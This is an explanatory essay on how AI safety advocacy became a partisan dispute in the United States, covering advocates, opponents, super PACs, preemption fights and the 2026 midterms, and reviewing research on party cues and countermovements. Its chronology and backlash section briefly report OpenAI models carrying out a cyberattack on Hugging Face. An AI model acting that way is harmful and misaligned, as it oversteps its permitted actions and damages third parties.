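# Partisan polarization and backlash over AI safety advocacy

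## What AI safety advocacy is and how it became a political dispute

AI safety advocacy is the organized effort to get governments or companies to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Advocates usually focus on large cyberattacks, biological weapons, and people losing control of the systems they have built. Most of their proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies develop these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. AI safety was largely a specialist cause until 2023. By December 2026 it faced well-financed opposition, President Donald Trump had denounced it, and American politicians had begun to divide over it by party, though unevenly.

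### Fears and demands

An open letter of 22 March 2023 brought AI safety advocacy to wide notice. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It warned of propaganda, the automation of jobs, and "nonhuman minds" that might eventually outnumber and replace people. The signatories said they did not want to stop AI development in general. They also called for lasting measures: regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The letter has more than 31,000 signatures.

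Since then, the demands have come to vary widely. Among the mildest is transparency, which means that developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei recalls that Anthropic, the company he heads, settled for transparency while the nature of the risks was still unclear. The company supported such laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). By June 2026, Amodei wanted binding rules modeled on those for aviation. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks.

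In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which their models improve so that safety work has time to keep up. He did not propose a halt, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. Under his plan, outside evaluators with an employee's access would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and on limits to the pace, and governments would seek worldwide coordination. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation. Some advocates think this is too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate".

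Others want to halt development. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator exists, according to Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested*. The same month, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill to have a federal standards agency adopt voluntary guidelines for tracking what AI agents do.

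Someone who "supports AI safety" may want anything from a voluntary guideline to a permanent ban, and a legislator can vote for incident reports but reject a pause. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the leading proposals in Congress in early December were federal safety standards, independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules, and that there was no clear consensus on which could reach a final bill.

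### The advocates

The advocates include several prominent researchers. Yoshua Bengio, the founder of a Montreal research institute, signed the 2023 letter (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence was like Russian roulette. Nonprofits also push for specific measures. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports mandatory audits for frontier developers, while a new group, Irreplaceable, launched a seven-figure campaign this December to halt all frontier development.

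Donors in effective altruism (EA), a movement whose adherents try to do the most good with their resources, supplied much of the early money for AI safety. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Adherents tried to work out which causes did the most good per dollar, and many came to believe that advanced AI could destroy humanity. They went to work on preventing that, often inside the AI companies. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz*, says the movement's patrons include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who gives through Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype. EA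 donors also helped fund Anthropic when it was starting out.

Opponents tend to treat EA and AI safety as one thing, which overstates the link. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that global health and development has for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI. Robinson is defending his own side, but the majorities that favor AI rules in surveys are also far larger than the movement. The link is useful to opponents because of who EA's members are. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of them leaned left, and describes the group as easy to caricature as elitist.

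Company leaders are the most awkward members of the coalition. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI both called for a slower pace in September 2026, but they run companies that build these systems. Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which large firms ask for rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* predicts an AI cartel ("doomer" is the opponents' pejorative for people who warn of AI catastrophe). The suspicion is fair to raise about companies, but it is harder to apply to academics such as Russell or to groups that want the companies to stop.

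### The opponents

Accelerationists want developers to build AI as fast as possible, with little or no regulation. Some believe this out of conviction about technology and growth, and investors also stand to profit from it. AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026) describes founders and funders at San Francisco's Tech Week who expected the government's hands-off approach to raise profits at companies that build AI-powered defense and security systems.

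Parts of the federal government take the same side. Trump wrote in September 2026 that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers pleased only China, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). His adviser David Sacks, a venture capitalist, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Forlini, the administration fears that regulation would cede ground to China and that a slowdown would sink a stock market lifted by AI shares. But the administration is not united. Minval Politika's *ИИ становится политической ловушкой для Трампа*, a summary of an article in The Economist, lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles among those who have long been aware of the risks.

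Another group of critics objects to AI safety advocacy for nearly the opposite reason from the accelerationists. They think talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now, such as biased automated decisions and deepfakes, and they often want more regulation of the companies. Colorado's recent legislation is closer to their concerns than to a pause. It gives people a right to request human review after a consequential automated decision goes against them, as Colorado Politics' *Survey* (2026) explains. These critics and the safety advocates can cooperate. For example, the campaign group Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute published a joint letter in October 2023 on both present harms and emerging threats.

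### How American lawmaking bears on the dispute

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it the same way, as Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI oversight. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so most binding American rules on AI development have come from the states.

That is why much of the dispute concerns preemption, federal action that blocks or overrides state laws. Supporters say a patchwork of state rules would stifle innovation and burden companies. Opponents want states to keep their power to act, especially while no federal statute exists to replace state laws. The question splits both parties to some degree. HillFaith's *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) publicized a survey in which 57% of congressional aides preferred a combination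 of federal and state rules, and Republican aides showed a notable interest in preserving state powers.

Groups on both sides spend on elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light federal rules. Public First wants stricter ones, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that half of the $80 million raised by its super PAC came from Anthropic. A key point of contention between such committees is whether federal rules should preempt state AI laws, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

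Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, but Trump keeps his veto, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). A regulatory bill would also need 60 votes in the Senate, more than the Democrats will hold, as a spokesman for Leading the Future stressed in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Any federal AI law in the next two years will need Republican support, so it matters a good deal whether the issue hardens along party lines.

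### A short chronology

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a six-month pause.
- October 2023: Biden signs an executive order on AI oversight.
- January 2025: Trump repeals the order on the first day of his second term.
- February 2025: Governments meet in Paris for the AI Action Summit, with less emphasis on safety than at earlier summits.
- August 2025: Leading the Future launches.
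- December 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- June 2026: Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, loses a Democratic primary for Congress.
- July 2026: OpenAI's models carry out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.
- September 2026: Amodei calls for slower development; Trump and his officials attack the advocates, and AI companies sign a voluntary accord with him.
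- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections.

### Voters, politicians and organized opponents

People who say that AI safety "has become partisan" may mean any of several things, and the evidence for each is different.

Partisan polarization may mean a gap between the parties' voters, measured as the difference between the percentages of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer. In Colorado's 8th Congressional District, one of the most competitive in the state, a University of Maryland survey found that 80% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans supported a new federal agency for AI, and 71% and 72% supported government audits of AI programs. Both gaps are small, with Republicans slightly more favorable to regulation. One district cannot represent the country, but Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million*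 (2026) reports that Pew also found the parties level nationally in 2025, with about half of each more concerned than excited about AI.

Politicians can split by party on issues where their voters agree. Newsroom America's *Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade* (2026) relays a scorecard on which Republicans in Congress average 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 on data centers, where a higher score means leaning toward building them. The averages on national security are much closer, at 4.4 and 3.9, and some members cross party lines. Views on data centers are separate from views on losing control of AI, so the larger gap is little evidence of a party divide over safety itself. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) addresses safety more directly. It counts 42 senators in the next Congress who have made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously, but doesn't break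 the total down by party. An AI model made the initial ratings, and Amram then checked them for nearly every senator.

Organized opposition does not have to follow party lines. Leading the Future has one affiliate for Democratic candidates, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, 2026). Leading the Future looks for candidates in either party who oppose a patchwork of state rules, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). In the clearest case, the Bores race, Think Big spent over $8 million against a Democrat in a Democratic primary, and Public First spent $15 million to support him.

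Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, while many Democrats campaigned against the AI industry. If that pattern holds, opposition to the industry, which began in both parties, may become mainly Democratic.

### Whether advocacy caused the opposition

Backlash here means opposition that would not have arisen, or would have been weaker, without an advocacy effort. The Dossier says the "doomers" provoked a backlash with their September campaign, but the opposition began earlier. Trump had repealed the Biden order twenty months before the campaign, Leading the Future was already a year old, and Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee* had carried an attack on effective altruism and "AI-doomerism" in September 2025. Trump's "conspiracy" post came two days after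 Amodei's essay, which may have intensified the opposition or given it a better target but cannot have created it.

Those earlier moves came after the 2023 letter, so it could have contributed to them, but there are other explanations. Investors stood to lose from regulation no matter how advocates asked for it, and a president who saw AI as a race with China had his own reason to resist limits. Leading the Future modeled itself on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, so its method did not come from a dispute with AI safety advocates. The same events can also affect both sides. Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to slow down, and the run of hacks it belonged to made the administration's policy harder to defend before an election. The backlash has also spurred advocacy. Bores's defeat mobilized safety advocates, NDTV Profit reports, and Brockman then dropped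 a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future amid protests from OpenAI's employees.

Many of the Democrats who won the election had run against the AI industry, but NPR describes a campaign mainly about the cost of living and perceived corruption, so the vote was not a referendum on AI safety. Establishing a backlash would require comparing similar places, officials or audiences that did and did not encounter the advocacy. That comparison is hard to find for the September campaign because nearly everyone in national politics heard it in the same week.

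## How new technology issues become partisan

Political scientists usually explain the process as starting with elite cues, which are statements or acts by politicians, parties or commentators that signal to followers what position to take. Most voters have weak views on a new issue, or none. When prominent politicians publicly take opposing sides, people who follow politics closely notice their party's position and adopt it, and less attentive supporters pick it up later. If the disagreement lasts, the position becomes part of what it means to be a Democrat or a Republican. People's views on the issue come to line up with their party, which is called party sorting.

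AI seems to meet the first condition. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found limited knowledge of AI and automation. Pessimism about jobs was widespread, however, so many respondents already had opinions on the subject.

### Hearing a cue and accepting it

The best-known version of the theory comes from Zaller (1992), in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. He starts from the fact that people differ greatly in how much attention they pay to politics. A message can change someone's mind only if the person first receives it and then accepts it. In its simplest form:

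chance of change = chance of hearing the cue × chance of accepting it once heard

People who follow politics closely hear more political messages, but they are also better at recognizing and rejecting those that conflict with their loyalties. Zaller's resistance axiom, reproduced in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, holds that people resist arguments that conflict with their views only to the extent that they know enough to see the conflict. Someone who ignores politics rarely hears these messages, but may therefore accept one from either side.

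*Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller, 1991) had already extended the model to two opposing streams of messages. *The RAS Model*, a later test of the theory, explains that if both streams are intense and about equally visible, opinion should divide by party, most sharply among the most politically aware. A split over AI could therefore appear among politically attentive people well before it appeared in the whole electorate.

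In a hypothetical example, two parties are equal in size, and in each party 70% of supporters favor mandatory safety tests for AI models and 30% oppose them. Party A's leader then publicly opposes the tests, and Party B's leader publicly supports them. In each party, 40% of supporters hear their leader's position, and 30% of those who hear it and disagree switch to the leader's side. A supporter who disagrees with the leader therefore has a 12% chance of switching (0.4 × 0.3).

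| Invented example | Party A (leader opposes tests) | Party B (leader favors tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Support before the cue | 70% | 70% |
| Share who disagree with the leader | 70% | 30% |
| Change in support | −8.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Support after the cue | 61.6% | 73.6% |

The parties now differ by 12 points, although 88% of the people who disagreed with their leader still do. Support across both parties has fallen only from 70% to 67.6%, so a poll that reported just the total would show little change. Most of the gap comes from Party A, because more of its supporters initially disagreed with their leader. If Party B's leader had kept quiet, the gap would still have been 8.4 points, so one party's leadership can start to polarize a popular policy on its own.

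A second round of equally effective cues would widen the gap to almost 23 points, but it would probably move fewer people than the first, since those who are easiest to persuade tend to move first. The example also assumes that each party sends a single message, which the Republicans have not done on AI. In June 2026 Representative Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida with Trump's endorsement, described a "slight disagreement" with the president over Trump's preference for a national approach, according to the Washington Examiner's *Byron Donalds voices rare disagreement with Trump on AI policy* (2026). NOTUS obtained a memo in which a Republican strategist warned the party's congressional leaders that preemption could alienate voters. Republicans who hear both Trump and his critics within the party get a weaker cue than the example assumes.

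### Do voters follow politicians, or choose them?

Parties could also come to differ because voters pick the party that already agrees with them. To distinguish this from voters adopting their party's view, researchers need to know whether voters formed their opinion or chose their party first.

In *Issue Evolution* (1989), Edward Carmines and James Stimson traced how race came to divide the American parties. In the 1950s, neither party in Congress was clearly more liberal on race. Party leaders diverged on the issue around the 1964 election, when the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, opposed the Civil Rights Act that President Lyndon Johnson had signed. Voters then began to see a difference between the parties, and their own views and loyalties lined up with it over the following years. Carmines and Stimson thought most issues develop differently. Many fade, and others become extensions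 of a dispute the parties already have.

In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used repeated interviews with the same people and found that voters rarely switched to a politician because they agreed with the politician's policies. More often, they learned the position of a politician they already supported and then adopted it. For example, during the 2000 campaign George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market. People who learned where the candidates stood on this tended to move toward the position of the candidate they already preferred.

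Matthew Levendusky's *The Partisan Sort* (2009) connects these individual changes to the parties as a whole. Lelkes and Sniderman, in *Ideological asymmetry of the American party system*, call it the most detailed examination of how sorting varies by policy. Levendusky argued that as politicians moved apart, voters could more easily see which views belonged with which party. Voters then aligned their views with their party, more often by changing their views than by changing party. They can sort this way without becoming more extreme, as when a moderate Democrat adopts the party's moderate position on AI.

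There is evidence of the same behavior outside the United States. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, studied two reforms in Finland and found that voters' preferences shifted in response to welfare measures from the parties they supported. But people's views can also change their party identity, as research cited in *Policy basis of group sentiments* found for culture-war issues. If some people come to care about AI as strongly as others care about abortion, they may change parties over it.

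*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 American and Canadian adults whose beliefs about AI's economic effects already matched their political preferences. People who saw AI as a threat tended to want restrictions, while optimists preferred retraining and education. The researchers think politicians could exploit this division. The survey was conducted at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether party loyalty produced the beliefs.

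### Cohen's experiments on party and policy

*Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) reports four experiments with American students. In the first, 48 liberals and 31 conservatives with strong views on welfare each read an invented newspaper report on one of two welfare plans. The generous plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and included full medical insurance, food stamps, housing and day-care subsidies, and college tuition. The harsh plan paid $250 a month, offered partial medical insurance, and stopped after 18 months. Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans backed the plan, and the other half read the reverse.

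On a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor), liberals gave a plan 5.46 on average if Democrats backed it and 3.15 if Democrats opposed it. Conservatives gave 5.49 to a plan with Republican backing and 2.69 to one without. The plan's provisions had no significant effect on which students liked it. Liberals rated the harsh plan 5.70 when Democrats supported it and the generous plan 3.75 when Republicans supported it.

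Cohen's second experiment, with 54 liberals, added a comparison group that read nothing about the parties. Those students preferred the generous welfare plan to the harsh one, 4.75 to 3.31. With party labels attached, students rated a harsh Democratic plan 5.00 and a generous Republican plan 3.20. The labels affected students who said they knew a lot about welfare just as much as the others. The third experiment used 31 conservatives, who saw both plans side by side. Without labels they preferred the harsh plan, 4.71 to 3.00, but they preferred the generous plan, 5.00 to 3.57, when Republicans supported it and Democrats supported the harsh one.

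The fourth experiment, on a job-training program, showed how people justify the change to themselves. Support among 49 liberals was 4.97 when the report did not mention the Democrats' position and 3.67 when it said that Democrats opposed the program. The students also wrote editorials that they believed policymakers would use. Of those who had not been told about the Democrats' opposition, 76% argued for the program, while 71% of those who had been told argued against it. Those who had been told were also more likely to imagine that the program involved menial or badly paid jobs. In all four experiments, the students said that their party's position had influenced them less than the details of the policy or their own philosophy of government.

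These results are not estimates of what a real politician can do, because Cohen chose committed partisans, used small samples, and described the parties as almost unanimous. In the first three experiments, the cue also included quotations from politicians, but an additional test with 29 liberals used only the percentages and still found an effect (5.20 without the cue and 4.07 with it).

People can also take cues from the party they oppose. Ma and Miles (2025) varied the parties' positions on a hypothetical trade agreement, and support fell when people read that their own party opposed it or that the other party supported it. If the same is true of AI, one party's endorsement of a safety bill could reduce support for it in the other party.

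### When cues are weak

*Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* (Tappin and Hewitt, 2021) refers to "perhaps hundreds" of survey experiments in which party cues influenced policy opinions. The effect varies a great deal, partly because of how firmly people already hold their views. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* surveyed the same people twice and found that cues were less likely to change their views on issues they considered important, particularly when the cue went against their party's usual position. *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* reviews research in which party cues had little effect on views about abortion.

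Information about the policy can also offset a party cue. In an experiment described by LSE (2019), Democrats supported whichever tax their party backed, sales or income, until they learned that sales taxes are regressive. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, ran two large experiments to separate the effect of information from that of cognitive effort. Policy information weakened the influence of party cues, but getting people to think harder did not.

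This seems to conflict with Cohen's findings, because his students had the details of the welfare plans and followed their party anyway. He used small samples of committed partisans and near-unanimous party cues, which may account for much of the difference. The two sets of experiments had consistent results on effort, since Cohen's students reported reading just as carefully with party labels as without them. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) adds that the effect of information varied by issue, and that some people might use policy details to work out what their social group would want.

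Evidence from other issues suggests that cues could strongly affect opinion on technical AI questions on which few people have a settled view, such as which models need an outside audit. Cues may have less effect on whether people think AI companies should answer for harm to children, because people can judge that proposal by values they already hold.

### Has anyone tested party cues on AI?

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied the position of a party or its leader on an AI safety measure and reported how opinion changed. Mitts and Raviv (2024) come close in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*. They designed a preregistered experiment (one whose plan is recorded beforehand) within a representative American survey. It randomly varied the content and source of messages about AI, then measured support for regulation, though the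 abstract reports no results. The experiment covers racial bias in automated decisions, job automation, and the social effects of language models, but not loss of control.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) had people read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic or Republican candidates and measured their support for a moratorium on powerful AI systems, among other outcomes. This design tests whether people excuse their own party's conduct, so it cannot show whether they would adopt their party's policy.

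Two advocacy polls mention Trump, but they can't measure the effect of his name because neither included a similar group that was asked the same question without it. For its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), ARI told 750 Republican voters in May that Trump was considering a plan for the government to test advanced AI for national security risks before release, and 77% supported it. They might have supported testing anyway, since 83% had just said they were concerned that hostile governments, terrorists or criminals could exploit AI. Demand Progress (2025) told 747 Democrats that Trump and some Republicans were the main sponsors of a bill to block state AI laws, and about 70% wanted Democratic leaders to oppose it.

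Researchers could run the missing experiment simply by describing the same testing requirement to everyone and randomly telling some Republicans that Trump supports it, others that he opposes it, and others nothing about him. Both versions would have some basis in his record, since he considered tests in May and dismissed new guardrails in September.

### Where legislators get their positions

Cue theory explains why voters follow politicians, but not how politicians choose a side. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), examined this in American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, when AI was a new issue for most of them. They surveyed legislators and studied the hearings, debates and votes on four laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

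The survey began in December 2021 with emails to 7,355 legislators. Offices representing 129 legislators in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2%. On general questions, 96% supported careful management of AI and 65% thought it better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed on more specific questions.

| State legislators' answers | Democrats | Republicans |
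|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automation of labor | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51% | 18% |
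| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. A sample this small could easily miss a real difference of 15 points, so the small gaps are weak evidence of agreement. The gaps on policing, weapons and formal regulation are too large to attribute to the small sample. Legislators who answer an email about AI may also be more interested in it than their colleagues.

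Jacobson and her colleagues used the survey and the four laws to identify four "partisan triggers": how legislators define the problem, which policy tool they propose, which stakeholders take part, and which policy area the bill falls into.

A 2019 Idaho bill shows how much support for legislation can depend on how the problem is defined. The bill dealt with software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Its supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents disputed this, and a representative of the state's defense lawyers called the bill a solution in search of a problem. The Republican sponsor then turned to transparency, saying the public needed to see inside the "black box". He removed the requirement that the software be free of bias, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. The final law no longer addressed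 the possible racial bias that its supporters had first raised.

Illinois used a different policy tool when it amended its law on AI video interviews. The original 2019 law required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess the interviews, and it passed with support from both parties. Two years later, the amendment required companies that relied only on AI to choose candidates for in-person interviews to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. Although it contained no enforcement provisions, a small group of Republicans voted against it, and some critics called it a burden on small businesses. The amendment also put racial bias at the center of the debate, so the change in policy tool may not fully explain the opposition.

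Colorado passed two laws with very different coalitions. In 2021, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed a bill on discrimination in AI-based insurance pricing or asked for radical changes to it. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, no academics testified, and it passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools. Six academics supported it, the police chiefs' association wanted a pause, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the developer Clearview AI. More Republicans voted for this bill than for the 2021 bill, although it was the stronger regulation. Bail insurers, whose business the risk software threatened, helped draft the Idaho bill.

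Jacobson and colleagues developed the idea of "subsystem shopping" from the fourth trigger, the policy area. A policy subsystem is the set of legislators, agencies, lobbies and familiar arguments around an area such as education or criminal justice. Because AI touches many areas, a bill's supporters can look for the one where they expect the least resistance. The Colorado bill combined schools with policing, which helped keep it out of the usual partisan argument about crime. In Idaho, supporters presented the software as one case of government using AI, and a civil liberties group's account of a dispute over Medicaid algorithms interested legislators who had been opposed.

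Jacobson and colleagues argue that the opportunity for bipartisan laws has since narrowed. AI became tied to issues on which the parties already disagreed, and developers' initially scattered lobbying became better coordinated. Legislators also moved from notice and disclosure to stronger tools. Some of the early agreement may have been what Jacobson and colleagues call "pseudo-consensus". Democrats could accept a notice requirement as a first step toward stricter rules, while Republicans could accept it as a light burden that implicitly approved the use of AI.

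The evidence for early cooperation is stronger than the evidence for its decline, because the survey and the cases end in 2022. Illinois fits the argument, but Colorado went from a party-line vote to a bipartisan one in a year. The four cases also include only bills that became law. If party conflict blocked others, the cases make AI lawmaking look more cooperative than it was.

None of these laws dealt with frontier AI. Loss of control is a new problem with no obvious place in older party disputes, which on this account should make agreement easier. Agreeing on a remedy may be harder. Republican legislators were about 31 points less supportive than Democrats of expanding government's capacity and expertise in AI, and mandatory testing would require a good deal of both.

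## When advocacy provokes organized opposition: theory and tests

Jacobson and her colleagues observed that AI developers coordinated their lobbying better as legislators turned to stronger tools. Sociologists who study protest would have expected something like this. Since about 1980, they have tried to explain when countermovements appear, meaning organized efforts to oppose another movement's demands.

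### When countermovements form

One of the earliest analyses of countermovements was Tahi Mottl's *The Analysis of Countermovements* (1980). Mottl defined a countermovement as resisting social change, whether or not another movement was demanding that change, according to Simin Fadaee's review of the field in *Women's Movements and Countermovements* (Derichs and Fennert, 2014). David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg later defined it instead as a movement that makes claims contrary to those of an original movement. Their definition fits the dispute over AI better, because under Mottl's the safety advocates look more like the countermovement, since they want to slow or control change while accelerationists want it faster.

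Mayer Zald and Bert Useem, in *Movement and Countermovement Interaction* (1987), argued that any visible movement creates the conditions for its own opposition. It attacks established interests and burdens other people, which gives them a grievance that organizers can build on. It also has what they called a "demonstration effect", in which opponents see that collective action can work and try it themselves.

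In *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996), Meyer and Staggenborg proposed three conditions under which a countermovement is likely:

- the original movement shows signs of success;
- its goals threaten the interests of some group;
- political allies are available to help the opponents organize.

They added that opposition is more likely to last if its leaders can present the dispute as part of a larger conflict over values.

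AI safety met all three conditions by early 2025. Biden had signed his executive order, the rules under discussion would have cost developers and investors money, and Trump had returned to office and revoked the order. Opponents could also tie the issue to a larger conflict by describing incident reports and audits as a threat to American innovation and to the US position in the race with China.

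This is only weak evidence that the advocates caused the opposition. Nearly every movement that has some success threatens someone, and people with money at stake can usually find a politician to help them, so the theory would fit many histories of AI policy equally well. The theory also describes movements better than companies. Fadaee distinguishes a social movement, which people can join and leave easily, from an interest group, which is more tightly organized and exists to influence policy. A super PAC with a few rich donors is closer to an interest group, and it can start work without recruiting followers.

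If Meyer and Staggenborg are right, opponents respond to a movement's chances of winning and to what they would lose if it won, so a gentler tone offers advocates limited protection. A polite campaign for an expensive law that might pass should therefore provoke more organized opposition than an alarming campaign for a law with no chance of passing.

### How each side changes the other's tactics

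Once both sides have organized, each has to respond to the other. Meyer and Staggenborg (2008), in *Opposing movement strategies in U.S. abortion politics*, traced this in events the New York Times reported between 1959 and 1996. Activists on both sides adapted their strategies to each other's actions and to the same political opportunities. Critical events can also rearrange coalitions and organizations, according to *Movement and countermovement mobilization in the US abortion conflict*. For example, after the Supreme Court struck down state abortion bans in 1973, opponents of abortion turned to Congress, which cut off most Medicaid funding for abortion in 1976. When the Court reversed itself in 2022, abortion rights groups turned to state ballot measures.

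These were changes of venue, the place where officials or voters decide a question. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Elite Mobilization*, describe similar moves in the dispute over gay marriage. In June 2003, after several policy defeats, leaders of the Christian right formed the Arlington Group, which sought a federal marriage amendment and ballot measures to ban gay marriage in 13 states. As the public became more accepting of gay rights, the religious right put more effort into judicial appointments, because judges could neutralize laws passed by legislatures it was losing.

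*Mechanisms of Coalition Formation* (2023) uses the abortion rights movement before 1973 to argue that an organization entering a new venue often lacks the resources to win there and looks for a partner that has them. This may help explain why Public First's super PAC relied so heavily on Anthropic, although the company's money also gave critics more reason to suspect regulatory capture.

AI policy has moved between venues in much the same way. States acted when Congress did not, opponents responded by seeking preemption, and both sides put money into elections. Anyone measuring the opposition has to count all of these venues together, because otherwise a lobby that moves from a statehouse to Congress will look like a new backlash.

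### Do voters turn against a cause that advances?

Many people who warn advocates about backlash fear that a movement that pushes too hard will turn voters against it. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) sets a demanding standard for this kind of backlash. An event must threaten the status quo, opinion must then turn sharply against a policy or group, and the change must last. The term "mass backlash" usefully distinguishes this from opposition by organizations, which advocacy can also provoke while public opinion stays the same.

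*Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2016) tested for mass backlash against gay rights in an experiment with 2,402 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each person read one of four invented news stories, assigned at random. The stories were about a state court legalizing gay marriage, a state legislature legalizing it, a gay pride parade, and, for comparison, gun control. Participants then rated their warmth toward gays and lesbians, said whether they supported same-sex marriage, and said how important the issue was to them.

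If there had been a mass backlash, people who read about gay rights would have been colder toward gay people or more opposed to gay rights than those who read about gun control. The researchers found no such difference, either in the whole sample or among the people they thought most likely to react, such as evangelical Christians and strong believers in social hierarchy.

Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2013) also used real events, because an invented story about another state may be too mild to anger anyone. *Should we fear opinion backlash on gay marriage* compared people interviewed before and after the Supreme Court heard arguments in two marriage cases. If anything, the public had become warmer toward gays and lesbians. When the Court ruled in favor of gay couples that June, the researchers surveyed a new sample within days and again found no backlash.

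Those interviews came too soon to show a slow change in opinion, and Mechanical Turk users do not represent the country. Bishin and colleagues also checked larger surveys, and concluded that neither unrepresentative samples nor the possibility that backlash comes early in an issue's life could explain their results. They cite conflicting research in which the public became less supportive of legal homosexual relations after the Supreme Court's rulings in Bowers v. Hardwick and Lawrence v. Texas. But support for gay rights rose over the long run, so any such reversals did not last.

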